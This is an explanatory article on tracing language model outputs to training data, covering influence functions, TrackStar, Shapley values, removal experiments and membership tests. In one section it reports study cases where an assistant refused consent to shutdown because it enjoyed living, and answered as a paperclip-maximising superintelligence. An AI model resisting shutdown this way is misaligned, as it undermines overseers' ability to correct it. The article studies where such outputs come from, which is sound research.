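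Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write the estimate as

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, *z* for the training example and *f* for the output of interest, usually the log probability of a generated text given its prompt. The symbol ∇ marks a gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes with each weight.

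The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of the loss *L* on the example is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest. The minus sign reverses this direction because training lowers the loss. *H*, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average loss over all the training data. Multiplying by its inverse gives a change in the weights, which is smaller in directions where the average loss curves more sharply. Multiplying by the gradient of *f* gives the resulting change in the output. Dividing the result by the number of training examples, *N*, gives the predicted effect of adding another copy of the example, and reversing the sign gives the predicted effect of removing it.

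An influence estimate can be checked by hand for the mean of 2, 4 and 9. The model has one weight, *θ*, and its loss for each number *z* is ½(*θ* − *z*)². The total loss is lowest when *θ* is the mean, 5. The gradient of the loss for 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, the curvature is 1, and the output is *θ* itself, so the influence of 9 is 4. The predicted effect of removing 9 is −4/3, or about −1.33. The actual change is −2, because the mean of 2 and 4 is 3.

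The estimate is too small because it is calculated as if three numbers still determined *θ*, when only two are left. With *N* numbers, the true change is −4/(*N* − 1) and the estimate is −4/*N*, so the gap shrinks as *N* grows. If 300 numbers have a mean of 5, removing a 9 changes the mean by −0.01338, and the estimate is −0.01333.

This error is negligible with millions of documents, but a language model differs from a mean in other ways. Many settings of its weights fit the data about equally well, and developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The Hessian may then have no usable inverse, and the formula no longer has a clear meaning.

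### Fitting the estimate to a language model

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. The largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied has 52 billion weights, so its Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> entries. They therefore used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

EK-FAC starts from the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and adds a small constant so that the matrix always has an inverse. It treats the layers of the model as independent and represents each layer's part of the matrix by two much smaller ones, which describe how the layer's inputs vary together and how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full matrix would have 16 trillion entries, while the two small ones have 17 million in total. EK-FAC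 then corrects the approximation by measuring the curvature along each direction that the small matrices define. Grosse and colleagues applied the method only to the layers that process each token separately. These hold most of the weights, but the estimates miss any influence that acts through the attention layers.

The gradients are a second obstacle, because each training passage's gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. Calculating them for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining, and a simple implementation would repeat this for every output. Grosse and colleagues compressed the outputs' gradients so that hundreds fitted into memory. They could then calculate each training passage's gradient once, compare it with all the compressed gradients, and discard it.

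The researchers still could not search the whole corpus. One option was to consider only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the prompt and answer. This takes little compute, but it excludes passages related only in meaning. For most of their results, they instead scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages of 512 tokens each, and they acknowledge that they probably missed some passages with more influence.

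*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024) makes a different compromise with a method called TrackStar. It uses a random projection to reduce the gradient of each training passage to 65,536 numbers, then stores them. The stored gradients for all of English C4 take up 87 terabytes, but they let a researcher compare any new output with every passage the model trained on.

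TrackStar scores a passage by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the output's gradient. It first divides each part of a gradient by its typical size during training, then reduces the parts that all the test questions have in common. Without this second step, many of the top passages merely resemble the template of the questions. Ignoring the magnitude of the gradients, as cosine similarity does, mattered most. When Chang and colleagues included magnitude, long and irrelevant passages ranked high, and a passage that stated the relevant fact reached the top ten for only 1.5% of questions. Ignoring magnitude raised this to 39.3%, and the full method reached 51.5%.

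Similar methods work on the smaller datasets used in fine-tuning. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) selects instruction data for a particular skill by comparing gradients. According to Chang and colleagues, it also corrects for the typical size of each part of the gradient and ignores the gradient's overall length. Xiao and Aranguri compared a gradient-based ranking of this kind with their activation vectors, which take less compute.

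### What influential passages look like as models grow

Grosse and colleagues compared four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one test case, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down because it enjoyed living and learning. For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with this answer but were about other subjects, including Anglican bishops in the American colonies. For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal is sorry that its human crew cannot stay. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert.

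In a second case, the assistant answered a request to plan paperclip production as if it were a superintelligent agent. For the smallest model, one of the most influential passages was the word "paper" repeated many times. For the largest model, the most influential passages were nearly all articles about the dangers of powerful AI.

In the larger models, English training passages also influenced output in other languages. Grosse and colleagues translated two of their test cases and measured how much the same English passages influenced the translations. This influence was almost zero for the smallest model and grew with model size. A search for shared wording may therefore find a fair number of the influential passages for a small model but miss most of them for a large one.

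Few passages had much influence on their own. An influence of 1 means that adding one more copy of a passage would make the whole answer about 2.7 times as probable. In the eight distributions that Grosse and colleagues plotted, no passage reached 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. But for two famous quotations, the Gettysburg Address and the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the 100 most influential passages all contained nearly the same text. This shows that the method can detect copying, which makes it less likely that the assistant copied its other answers from a few documents.

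Grosse and colleagues infer that the assistant's talk of survival and power came from imitating stories and articles, since they saw no influential passages about complex planning. They call this evidence weak because an ability to plan could depend on so many passages that none would rank high. They also studied only pretrained models, so their results concern how such an answer became possible, but fine-tuning may explain why the assistant gave it.

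The most surprising finding was that a passage's influence depended heavily on word order. The passages with the most influence on "The first President of the United States was George Washington" mentioned the office before the name. To test this, the researchers wrote their own passages about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia. Rewording a passage hardly changed its influence as long as the name came last. If the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the office made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone and not from its link to the office. Order also mattered in translation. Putting the Chinese text before the English reduced one passage's influence on an English-to-Chinese translation from 0.116 to 0.030, while the Chinese text alone had an influence of 0.020.

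This result is about the estimate, which covers only small changes around the finished weights. During real training, a model might still learn to connect the two orders in ways the estimate cannot capture.

### Why an influential passage may not state the fact

If a model correctly completes "Carleton College is located in the following country", one would expect the most influential training passages to be about where the college is. Chang and colleagues tested this expectation on 5,415 facts, using an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained on C4. They compared TrackStar with BM25, the word-based ranking that OLMoTrace also uses, and with Gecko, a model that compares text embeddings.

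For each fact, they took the ten highest-ranked passages and checked whether any stated the fact. They then trained the finished model for one step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They call this a tail-patch.

| Ranking | A top-ten passage states the fact | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
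| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar found changed the model's answer more than twice as much as BM25's did. In a smaller test on sentences from Wikipedia, even sentences known to state the fact had less effect than the ones TrackStar chose.

The content of the passages explains part of this. Asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. The top passage was about a different man, the American political scientist Alemayehu Mariam, and the model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from the first name. Similarly, for a question about one man's native language, the top passage gave only his birthplace, Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. Of the top passages, 62% contained at least part of the answer. A model may also be more likely to produce a name that appears often in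 its training data, whatever the question is.

A passage may also have taught the model a fact so early in training that the passage's gradient is now close to zero. For example, the model learned early that Munich is in Germany, and the top passage for a question about the Munich Symphony Orchestra was about an orchestra in Amsterdam. Other results were noise, such as the top passage for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded, which came from a page about a comedy podcast.

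Larger models and longer training brought the two rankings closer together, so better models seem to depend more on passages that state the fact. The method is also useful for examining wrong answers. For 28.5% of the 1,592 answers marked wrong, TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer, and many of these answers were acceptable. For example, the model described Ricky Gervais as an actor, but the answer key listed him as a comedian.

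### How reasoning differs from recalling facts

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) estimated how much documents containing 2.5 billion pretraining tokens influenced the outputs of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They compared factual questions with three kinds of simple mathematical problem.

For factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed from question to question. For mathematical problems of the same kind, a document that influenced one answer often had a similar influence on the others, even though the numbers differed. Many of the most influential documents showed how to reach a solution with a formula or code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general procedure from documents with similar reasoning, instead of retrieving answers.

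Problems of one kind also share much of their wording, and TrackStar needed a special correction to stop shared templates from dominating its rankings. The similar influence across problems is therefore less convincing evidence that the models learned a method than the content of the documents is. In terms of the four relations, the corpus may contain many examples of the method for a new calculation without containing its answer.

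*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) uses "procedural" in a different sense, to mean abstract, structured data that a model trains on before it sees ordinary text. Models trained on this data first learned better from language, code and mathematics afterwards. The result makes it more plausible that a model can learn facts and ways of handling information separately, but it does not show which web documents teach the latter.

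### Working backwards from the generated text

A newer method avoids computing a gradient for every training passage. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start from the generated text and make two altered copies of the model. Ten small training steps make the text more probable in one copy, and ten steps in the opposite direction make it less probable in the other. They then measure the loss of every training passage under both copies:

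score of *x* = |loss of *x* in the first copy − loss of *x* in the second copy|

This may work because, when the output is the log probability of a text, swapping the training passage and the generated text in the influence formula gives the same number. Training on the passage would therefore change the log probability of the generated text about as much as training on the generated text would change that of the passage.

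Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on two small GPT-2-style models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and one on books from Project Gutenberg. They trained each model for one step on the top-ranked passages and measured the absolute percentage change in the probability of the generated text.

| Ranking | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Gutenberg, top 1 | Gutenberg, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
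| Random | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| Bidirectional method | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

The new method did best when 20 passages counted, and its lead was largest on the books, where the model had more style to learn. When only one passage counted, BM25 did best on Wikipedia and Gecko did best on the books. The comparison is unfair to TrackStar because Berdoz and colleagues ran it without the correction for what the test questions have in common.

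The method also does not distinguish passages that would make the text more probable from those that would make it less probable, so a high rank alone does not show that a passage helped to produce the text. Each new text requires two passes over the whole training corpus, which is feasible for 230 million tokens but not for several trillion.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), by Jianhui Chen, Yuzhang Luo and Liangming Pan, traces interpretable parts of a model back to its training data, whereas other studies trace an output. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report that targeted changes to the pretraining data altered how certain attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, emerged. The model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt changed at the same time. Changing the data gives stronger evidence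 than ranking training examples, although the result applies only to the models and data in that experiment.

### How researchers check the estimates

The most direct way to check a ranking is to remove its top examples and retrain the model. Berdoz and colleagues did this for four texts generated by the Gutenberg model, removing between 0.1% and 0.6% of the training data each time. The loss on the texts rose more when they removed the passages their method chose than when they removed those chosen by any of the other rankings. This supports the method, but four texts are too few to show how often it works.

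A more systematic check, the linear datamodelling score, uses many random subsets of the data. Researchers train a model on each subset and record its output. They also add up the estimated influences of the examples in the subset, which gives a prediction. The score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual outputs. For the numbers 2, 4 and 9, the influences divided by *N* are −1, −0.33 and 1.33, so the subsets of two numbers give:

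| Numbers kept | Sum of estimates | Actual mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | −1.33 | 3.0 |
| 2 and 9 | 0.33 | 5.5 |
| 4 and 9 | 1.00 | 6.5 |

Both columns have the same order, so the score is a perfect 1, even though the estimate for removing the 9 was wrong by a third. A high score therefore means that the estimates rank subsets correctly, though they may still be wrong about the size of a change.

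This check requires many training runs, so researchers can only use it on small models. It is uncertain whether the result carries over to large ones. Matlin and colleagues cite Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry, who found that training data influences models of different sizes consistently. But in the study by Grosse and colleagues, the passages ranked most influential changed completely between the smallest and the largest model.

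Tail-patching takes little enough compute to use on large models, but it measures the effect of one more training step on a passage rather than the effect of removing that passage from the original training data. Even if the model learned a fact from a passage, the passage can score close to zero because further training on it has little left to change. TrackStar also has an advantage in this test because it compares gradients at the finished model, and those gradients largely determine the effect of the next training step. Its lead over BM25 in the table of facts may therefore overstate how much better it identifies the passages that influenced the model during training.

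### Do influence functions work for language models?

Several studies, starting with *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021), found that influence functions were often inaccurate for neural networks. Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 that most of the error came from comparing the estimates with the result of retraining the model from scratch. They argued that the formula cannot predict that result because a network has no single best setting of its weights and its training stops early. The formula does approximate a more local change, in which the trained model learns a little more from one example while its weights and its outputs on everything else stay close to what they were.

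Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against this local change. On their 810-million-parameter model, it did about as well as a much slower standard method and better than a plain comparison of gradients. They did not examine how well the local change represents what happens in real training. Bae and colleagues therefore defend the formula by giving up the claim that made it attractive, which was that it estimates what would have happened without the example.

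Such methods have also failed on large language models. TRAK, an earlier gradient-based method, did reasonably well when Chang and colleagues used it to find the right sentence among about 300 candidates, scoring 0.401 on a scale where 1 means that a correct sentence always comes first. With 19.6 million candidates, TRAK scored 0.001 and TrackStar scored 0.365. Chang and colleagues attribute TRAK's low score mainly to how it calculates gradients and to its failure to ignore their length. The problem was therefore at least partly one of implementation, but the small test did not reveal it.

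*IF-Guide* (Coalson and colleagues, 2025) used EK-FAC to find the source of toxic language in a small Pythia model. Matlin and colleagues report that removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

Coalson and colleagues then looked at single tokens instead of whole documents. They subtracted the influence on harmless text, which left small clusters of tokens that still scored high, about 2% of the total. Penalising these clusters during pretraining cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level in models with up to 1 billion parameters. Adding up the influence estimates over a document had hidden the useful information in them.

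Gradient-based rankings also passed the retraining test on OLMo 2's preference pairs. On this evidence, the estimates are good enough to suggest which data to remove or change, but concluding that a particular document caused a particular output still requires retraining the model.

### Reading ranked examples for a common pattern

To explain an output from a list of influential passages, someone has to work out what the passages have in common. Grosse and colleagues did much of this by reading the passages themselves. They also paid workers to summarise the most influential passages for seven test cases and describe how each related to the answer. The workers considered most of the passages relevant.

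However, readers would probably find connections in a list of unrelated passages too. If a reader knows that an answer is about survival, a story about a thirsty man in a desert looks relevant, but so might one about a hospital or a shipwreck. Mixing in low-influence passages without labelling them would show how much of the apparent pattern comes from the reader.

The choice of candidate passages can also create a pattern in the results. If the candidates are the 10,000 passages with the most similar wording, the top results will be about the same subject even if influence has nothing to do with subject. Grosse and colleagues also left out passages whose influence came from only a handful of tokens, because these often seemed irrelevant. The workers' summaries they published cover the full lists and mark these passages, and they say it is unclear whether the passages reflect errors or a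 real effect. If the effect is real, leaving them out makes the model look more sensible than it is.

Any of a document's properties could be responsible for its score. When Coalson and colleagues examined the documents with high scores for toxicity, they found that common function words, isolated unusual tokens in harmless text, and passages that really were toxic had all contributed. Labelling the whole list "toxic content" would therefore explain only some of the scores. TrackStar had a similar problem with a question about the language of the word "Présent", which the model answered with "English". One of the top passages repeated a notice that an entry was available only in English. The label "text about languages" would fit that passage, but the repetition of one word probably accounts for its score.

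In the experiment with the president of Astrobia, Grosse and colleagues tested explanations by writing new passages that differed in one property at a time and measuring the influence of each. This separated the effect of the name from that of the office, and the effect of word order from that of meaning, which reading the original passages could not have done. The experiment shows only which properties affect the influence estimate. Finding out whether the same properties affect the model requires changing the training data.

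### Judging attribution by the data it helps to choose

Matlin and colleagues make this last step the main purpose of attribution. They argue that it should identify properties of documents that developers can use to choose pretraining data, and that we should judge it by whether those choices are better than choices made with less computation. A ranking of documents applies only to the model that produced it. If the top-ranked documents share a useful property, developers can look for that property in other data without estimating influence again.

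Matlin and colleagues propose a demanding test. Researchers would find a promising property in one corpus, use it to select data from another, and compare the resulting model with models trained on data selected by ordinary quality filters. Each approach would get the same total compute, including any used to estimate influence. If the properties found by attribution do not produce a better model, Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails. They report no experiments of their own, and even the successful work on toxicity has not passed this test, because it reused tokens from a single corpus and did not compare its results with those of a low-compute classifier given the same total compute.

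They argue that past influence is a poor guide to future value. The documents that taught a model arithmetic may be useless once it can do arithmetic, while a proof it couldn't learn from early in training may be useful later. Removing a document, giving it more weight and replacing it with another are also different changes, so we can't use an estimate of one's effect to determine the effect of the others.

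The proposed test is more useful to developers than to someone trying to explain a habit such as the goblins in ChatGPT. An explanation of where a behaviour came from can be correct without improving the next training run, and Matlin and colleagues point out that a change to the data may help even though the reason for making it was wrong. For explaining a behaviour, the more relevant test is whether changing the suspected property of the data changes that behaviour without changing others.

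## Why a generated text often has no single source

People who ask where a model's answer came from may want different things. A publisher may want the text that the model copied, a fact-checker may want evidence that the answer is true, and a developer may want to know which data to delete so that the model stops giving that answer. These searches can lead to different documents, and deleting any single document may make no difference to the answer.

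### Three meanings of "source"

A matching source contains the same words as the generated text. A supporting source contains evidence for what the text claims. Removing an influential source from the training corpus would change the output. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls the search for supporting sources corroborative attribution and the search for influential sources contributive attribution. It notes that the two developed in separate fields and that researchers often use "attribution" loosely for both.

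The sources that match a generated text, influence it and best support it can differ. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) gave a model the opening words of a web page about a joint disease from a medical reference site called Medicine Central. The model continued with the page's exact description of the site, including the claim that it covers over 700 diseases and disorders, so that page is the matching source. But a new model trained without the passage wrote the same words, so the passage was not influential on its own. The site probably uses the same description on its pages about other diseases. The best support for the figure of 700 would be a list of the site's entries, which may not be in the training data.

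The tests by Chang and colleagues showed the same gap between support and influence in ordinary factual answers.

### Finding the document that supports an answer

Finding the document that backs up a claim is harder than reading it to check that it does. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a test in which they knew the right document in advance. They had three language models write encyclopedia articles about people, places and events that do not exist, and kept 3,537 of the articles. They then trained nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on these articles and asked them short questions about the content.

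The corpus also contained several rewritten versions of each article. Some kept the facts but changed the wording, and counted as correct sources. Others, which Li and colleagues call anti-documents, kept the subject, the style and much of the wording but left out or altered the facts needed to answer the questions. A search that only looks for similar text would probably rank anti-documents highly.

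The measure is Recall@10, the percentage of questions with at least one correct source among the ten highest-ranked documents. Li and colleagues also disguised the questions in four ways.

| Form of the question | Best text search | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Many content words replaced | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
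| Indirect | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

The text-search column favours text search, since it reports whichever of eleven methods did best for each model and type of question. Short answers give these methods very little text to search with. For plain questions to Llama-3.1-8B, one of the stronger methods had a Recall@10 of 4.3 when it searched with the answer alone and 33.3 when it searched with both the question and the answer.

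The trained ranker did better because Li and colleagues had trained it on answers with known sources, using anti-documents as examples of wrong matches. They tested it on articles it had not seen, although the language models had trained on all of them. Nobody has labelled answers with their sources in this way for an ordinary pretraining corpus, which is also vastly larger. Even in this favourable setting, the ranker missed the source for nearly half of the questions. Some of the misses on indirect questions may have occurred because the language models answered wrongly, and no article supports a wrong answer.

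Li and colleagues warn that a document's high rank is evidence of support but does not show that the document caused the answer. For example, their models trained on each article and its paraphrases, so removing only the original might well have left the answer unchanged.

### When either of two documents is enough

Suppose documents A and B are both relevant to a question, and we measure the probability of a particular answer after training with and without each document. The table shows two possible cases.

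| Documents in the corpus | Either is enough | The answer needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Only B | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If either document is enough, removing only A or only B changes nothing. Each therefore has an influence of 0, but removing both lowers the probability by 0.8.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, gives each document a share of this 0.8. The share is the document's average contribution across every possible order of adding the documents. Whichever of A and B is added first contributes 0.8 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets 0.4. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes this as averaging a document's influence over all possible subsets of the data, whereas removing the document from the full corpus measures its influence in only one subset.

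Each document's share of the effect shrinks as the number of copies grows. In *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, Bai and Zhi (2026) prove for a simplified model that removing any one of several interchangeable examples has no effect, while the Shapley value divides their joint effect equally. If 100 interchangeable documents had a joint effect of 0.8, each would get 0.008.

If the answer needs both documents, removing either one lowers the probability by 0.8. The two effects add up to 1.6, twice the effect of removing both. The Shapley value is 0.4 for each document, the same as when either document is enough on its own, so it does not show whether a document is essential or replaceable.

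Removing one document shows what would happen if only its owner withdrew it. Before trying to delete information from the model, a developer needs to know whether the answer depends on it, and can find out by removing the whole group of documents that share it. Shapley shares add up to the total, so they are useful for dividing credit or money, but they do not predict the effect of either removal.

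In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) propose using Shapley shares to pay copyright owners. In one experiment, they treated five parts of the Pile as if each belonged to a different owner. They fine-tuned a small Pythia model on different combinations of these parts and measured the probability each model assigned to a given text. For a medical abstract, the medical abstracts in the Pile received the largest share, and the full medical papers also scored highly. Wikipedia had a small positive value, and the proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative one, which the payment scheme would treat as zero.

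The number of possible combinations grows from 32 with five owners to more than a million with 20. *Local Shapley* (2026) notes that computing a Shapley value exactly is, in general, #P-hard, which means that no efficient method is known. Wang and colleagues therefore expect their scheme to work best with a handful of large owners, and they warn that the shares of very small sources would be tiny and noisy.

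Redundancy can also distort a ranked list. In one test by Bai and Zhi, the data fell into ten groups, but the ten examples with the highest Shapley values covered only six. A method that accounted for the examples already chosen covered 9.7 groups on average. A list of the ten most influential passages could similarly repeat the same information and omit other information that mattered.

### Text that survives its own removal

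The passage about Medicine Central comes from a larger experiment on whether removing a text from the corpus stops a model from writing it. Liu and colleagues trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 25. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 passages.

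They removed every exact copy of these 50-token passages, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages word for word.

Liu and colleagues searched the corpus for texts similar to a few randomly chosen survivors and found near-duplicates for all of them. Many of the survivors they published follow a template. A genealogy site, for example, repeats the same questions about each family's origin and coat of arms and changes only the name. A model trained on the pages for other families can complete the page for the McSweeneys without having seen it.

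A stricter filter removed any passage that shared a run of five or more tokens with one of the completed passages. Only about 1% of the completions then survived, and more of these were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. However, this filter removed 31% of the corpus, compared with 0.05% for the exact filter, so the smaller corpus may account for some of the drop.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took texts too recent for the models to have trained on and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. One method replaced about half of the tokens with random ones. After fine-tuning on such copies of a social media post, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original word for word. No single copy contained the full post, so the generated text came from the collection as a whole. A developer could train on a benchmark in the same way and hide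 this from a search for matching text.

A model can also recall facts after text stating them is removed from its training data. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes removing Persian sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a fact. The model still gave many of the facts correctly in Persian, and may have learned them from English text or from less direct evidence in Persian. Removing all mentions of the subject took out 8.5% of the Persian tokens and reduced the model's recall. A comparison with removing a similar number of tokens at random, which left the evidence for the facts in place, suggests that the loss of evidence caused the drop rather than the smaller corpus.

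A model can even infer a fact that only one article states. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) divides the facts specific to a Wikipedia article into two kinds by retraining a model without the article. A fact is "unique" if the retrained model cannot predict it, and "inferred" if the retrained model still assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to plausible wrong ones. The article is the obvious source for an inferred fact, but a model can predict the fact without training on the article.

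### Two models trained on the same data

These removal experiments compare one trained model with another, but chance differences between training runs can also change the output. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines an example's influence as the difference between the distribution of outputs from many training runs that include the example and the distribution from many runs that leave it out.

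The researchers can compare the two distributions' averages, their variances, or their Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The average alone can be misleading. Suppose every model trained without a certain document uses a particular greeting in half of its answers. When the document is included, half of the models always use the greeting and the others never do. The average is 50% in both cases, although the document changes how every model behaves. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one example shifted the average prediction most, while removing a different example changed the whole distribution most because it made the predictions much more variable.

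Random variation between training runs also makes the influence of a single document very hard to measure by retraining. Suppose that the rate at which models use a phrase varies between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and that removing a document lowers the average rate by 0.01 points. We would need about 80,000 runs with the document and 80,000 without it for this difference to be twice its standard error. If removing a large group of documents lowers the average by a full point, eight runs with the group and eight without it are enough.

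Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer another reply to the finding that influence functions poorly predict the results of retraining. They argue that removing one example is "not broken, just noisy", because a single retrained model does not reliably show the average effect. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that influence functions approximate the change in the distribution of trained models, even if there is no single best setting of the weights.

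The assumptions include training for long enough, with smaller and smaller steps, but developers of language models often stop training earlier. The experiments used small networks for tasks such as predicting the strength of concrete and recognising handwritten digits. They support the general idea but do not show that the estimates are accurate for a large language model.

### Patterns that depend on totals

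Some patterns come from how often something occurs across the whole corpus. In the earlier example of next-token frequencies, a context occurred 1,000 times and token A followed it 600 times. Removing one of those 600 passages lowers A's share from 0.6000 to 0.5996. An influence ranking would still put one of the passages first, but its rank would explain little about why the model favours A, which is best explained by the count.

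The repetition loops and empty translations described earlier also depended partly on properties of the whole corpus, which no single text has.

We can test such an explanation by changing the proportion. If we remove half of the passages in which A follows the context, its share drops to 300 out of 700, or about 0.43. A model trained on the new corpus should give A a lower probability, whichever 300 passages we removed. If the probability depends on which ones we remove, something other than the count must also contribute.

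### Answers written by other models

When other models wrote the post-training data, finding the origin of a generated text also requires finding where those models learned to write such text. According to Xiao and Aranguri, 20 language models wrote the answers in OLMo 2's preference data, and GPT-4o graded them. If a preference pair teaches OLMo 2 to comply with a harmful request, one of those 20 models wrote the preferred answer, having learned to comply from its own training data. That data may be secret and may also contain text from earlier models.

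The grader, GPT-4o, also contributed. If it had graded the refusal higher than the harmful answer, the same two texts could have taught OLMo 2 to refuse. Tracing the preferred answer to its author would therefore miss part of the cause.

How far back to search depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to correct the model can change the preference pair without knowing how its answers came about. But an author who suspects that one of the 20 models learned from her book has to look further back, and may not be able to. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the origins of training data, warns that proprietary data and biases can pass from one model to another in this way. It describes the earlier model's unknown training data as a second layer of uncertainty.

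The chain can also lead back to the same developer, as in OpenAI's account of the goblins. Reading the data may not reveal the traits it passes on, as the experiments on subliminal learning showed.

### When the training data is secret

For many commercial models, outsiders cannot search the training corpus or retrain the model without part of it. Hohensinner and colleagues attribute this secrecy to economic and proprietary interests. Researchers usually fall back on a membership test, which tries to determine from the model alone whether a given text was in its training data. A simple test checks whether the model predicts the text unusually well.

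To measure how reliable such a test is, researchers need texts that the model definitely did not train on but that otherwise resemble its training data. These are hard to find. If all the training texts in an evaluation are older than the other texts, for example, a program can separate the two groups by names and dates without using the model. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Das, Zhang and Tramèr that found similar systematic differences in existing evaluations. They also cite a 2024 argument by Duan and colleagues that membership in the training data can be inherently blurry for natural language. In 2025, Liu and colleagues still considered flawed evaluations an obstacle to progress on these tests.

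Their retraining experiment also reveals a weakness in another common test, which checks whether a model can complete a text word for word. Models trained without an exact copy of a text could often still complete it. Liu and colleagues nevertheless found a large overlap between the texts that models completed and the texts in their training data. Completing a long and unusual passage is therefore still good evidence that a model trained on it or on something very similar, but the test cannot show which.

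Whether a similar text should count as a source depends partly on the definition used. Developers use different rules to check whether test questions have leaked into their training data. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 50 characters for GPT-4, while Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens for Llama 3. The two rules could therefore disagree about whether the same text is in the training data.

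Some newer tests combine evidence from many related texts, such as all the articles from one newspaper. The combined evidence is stronger, but it can show only that the model probably trained on the collection, not which article influenced a particular answer. Even a perfect test for single documents couldn't show which one influenced the answer, because a model that trained on a document might have given the same answer without it.

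## Deciding whether a pattern deserves a category of its own

After tracing a pattern as far as the data allow, a researcher still has to decide whether to name it. A category comes with a rule that connects prompts to outputs, so other people can apply it to prompts its inventor never tried. A list of odd outputs does not help anyone predict the next one. Holtzman and colleagues propose that a good behaviour should reveal a lot about the output and be simple to describe.

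### How much a behaviour reveals

The first criterion is the mutual information between the output and what the behaviour predicts about it:

*I*(*M*(*X*, *R*); *B*(*X*)) = *H*(*M*(*X*, *R*)) − *H*(*M*(*X*, *R*) | *B*(*X*))

*X* is a random prompt, and *M*, *R* and *B* are the model, the source of randomness and the behaviour, as before. *H* is entropy, the average number of bits it takes to record an outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The first term on the right is the entropy of the output for someone who has not seen the prompt. The second is the entropy that remains once they know the prediction.

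Suppose that 20% of a model's answers contain a numbered list, and a researcher notices that most of these answers respond to requests for advice. A yes-or-no feature with probability *p* has an entropy of −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which gives:

| Prompts | Share of prompts | Answers with a list | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 20% | 0.722 |
| Requests for advice | 25% | 60% | 0.971 |
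| Other prompts | 75% | 6.7% | 0.353 |

With the rule, the average entropy is 0.25 × 0.971 + 0.75 × 0.353, or about 0.508, so the rule reduces entropy by about 0.21 bits per answer. It leaves us less certain about requests for advice, since 60% is closer to 50% than 20% is. The whole gain comes from the other prompts, where we now know that lists are rare.

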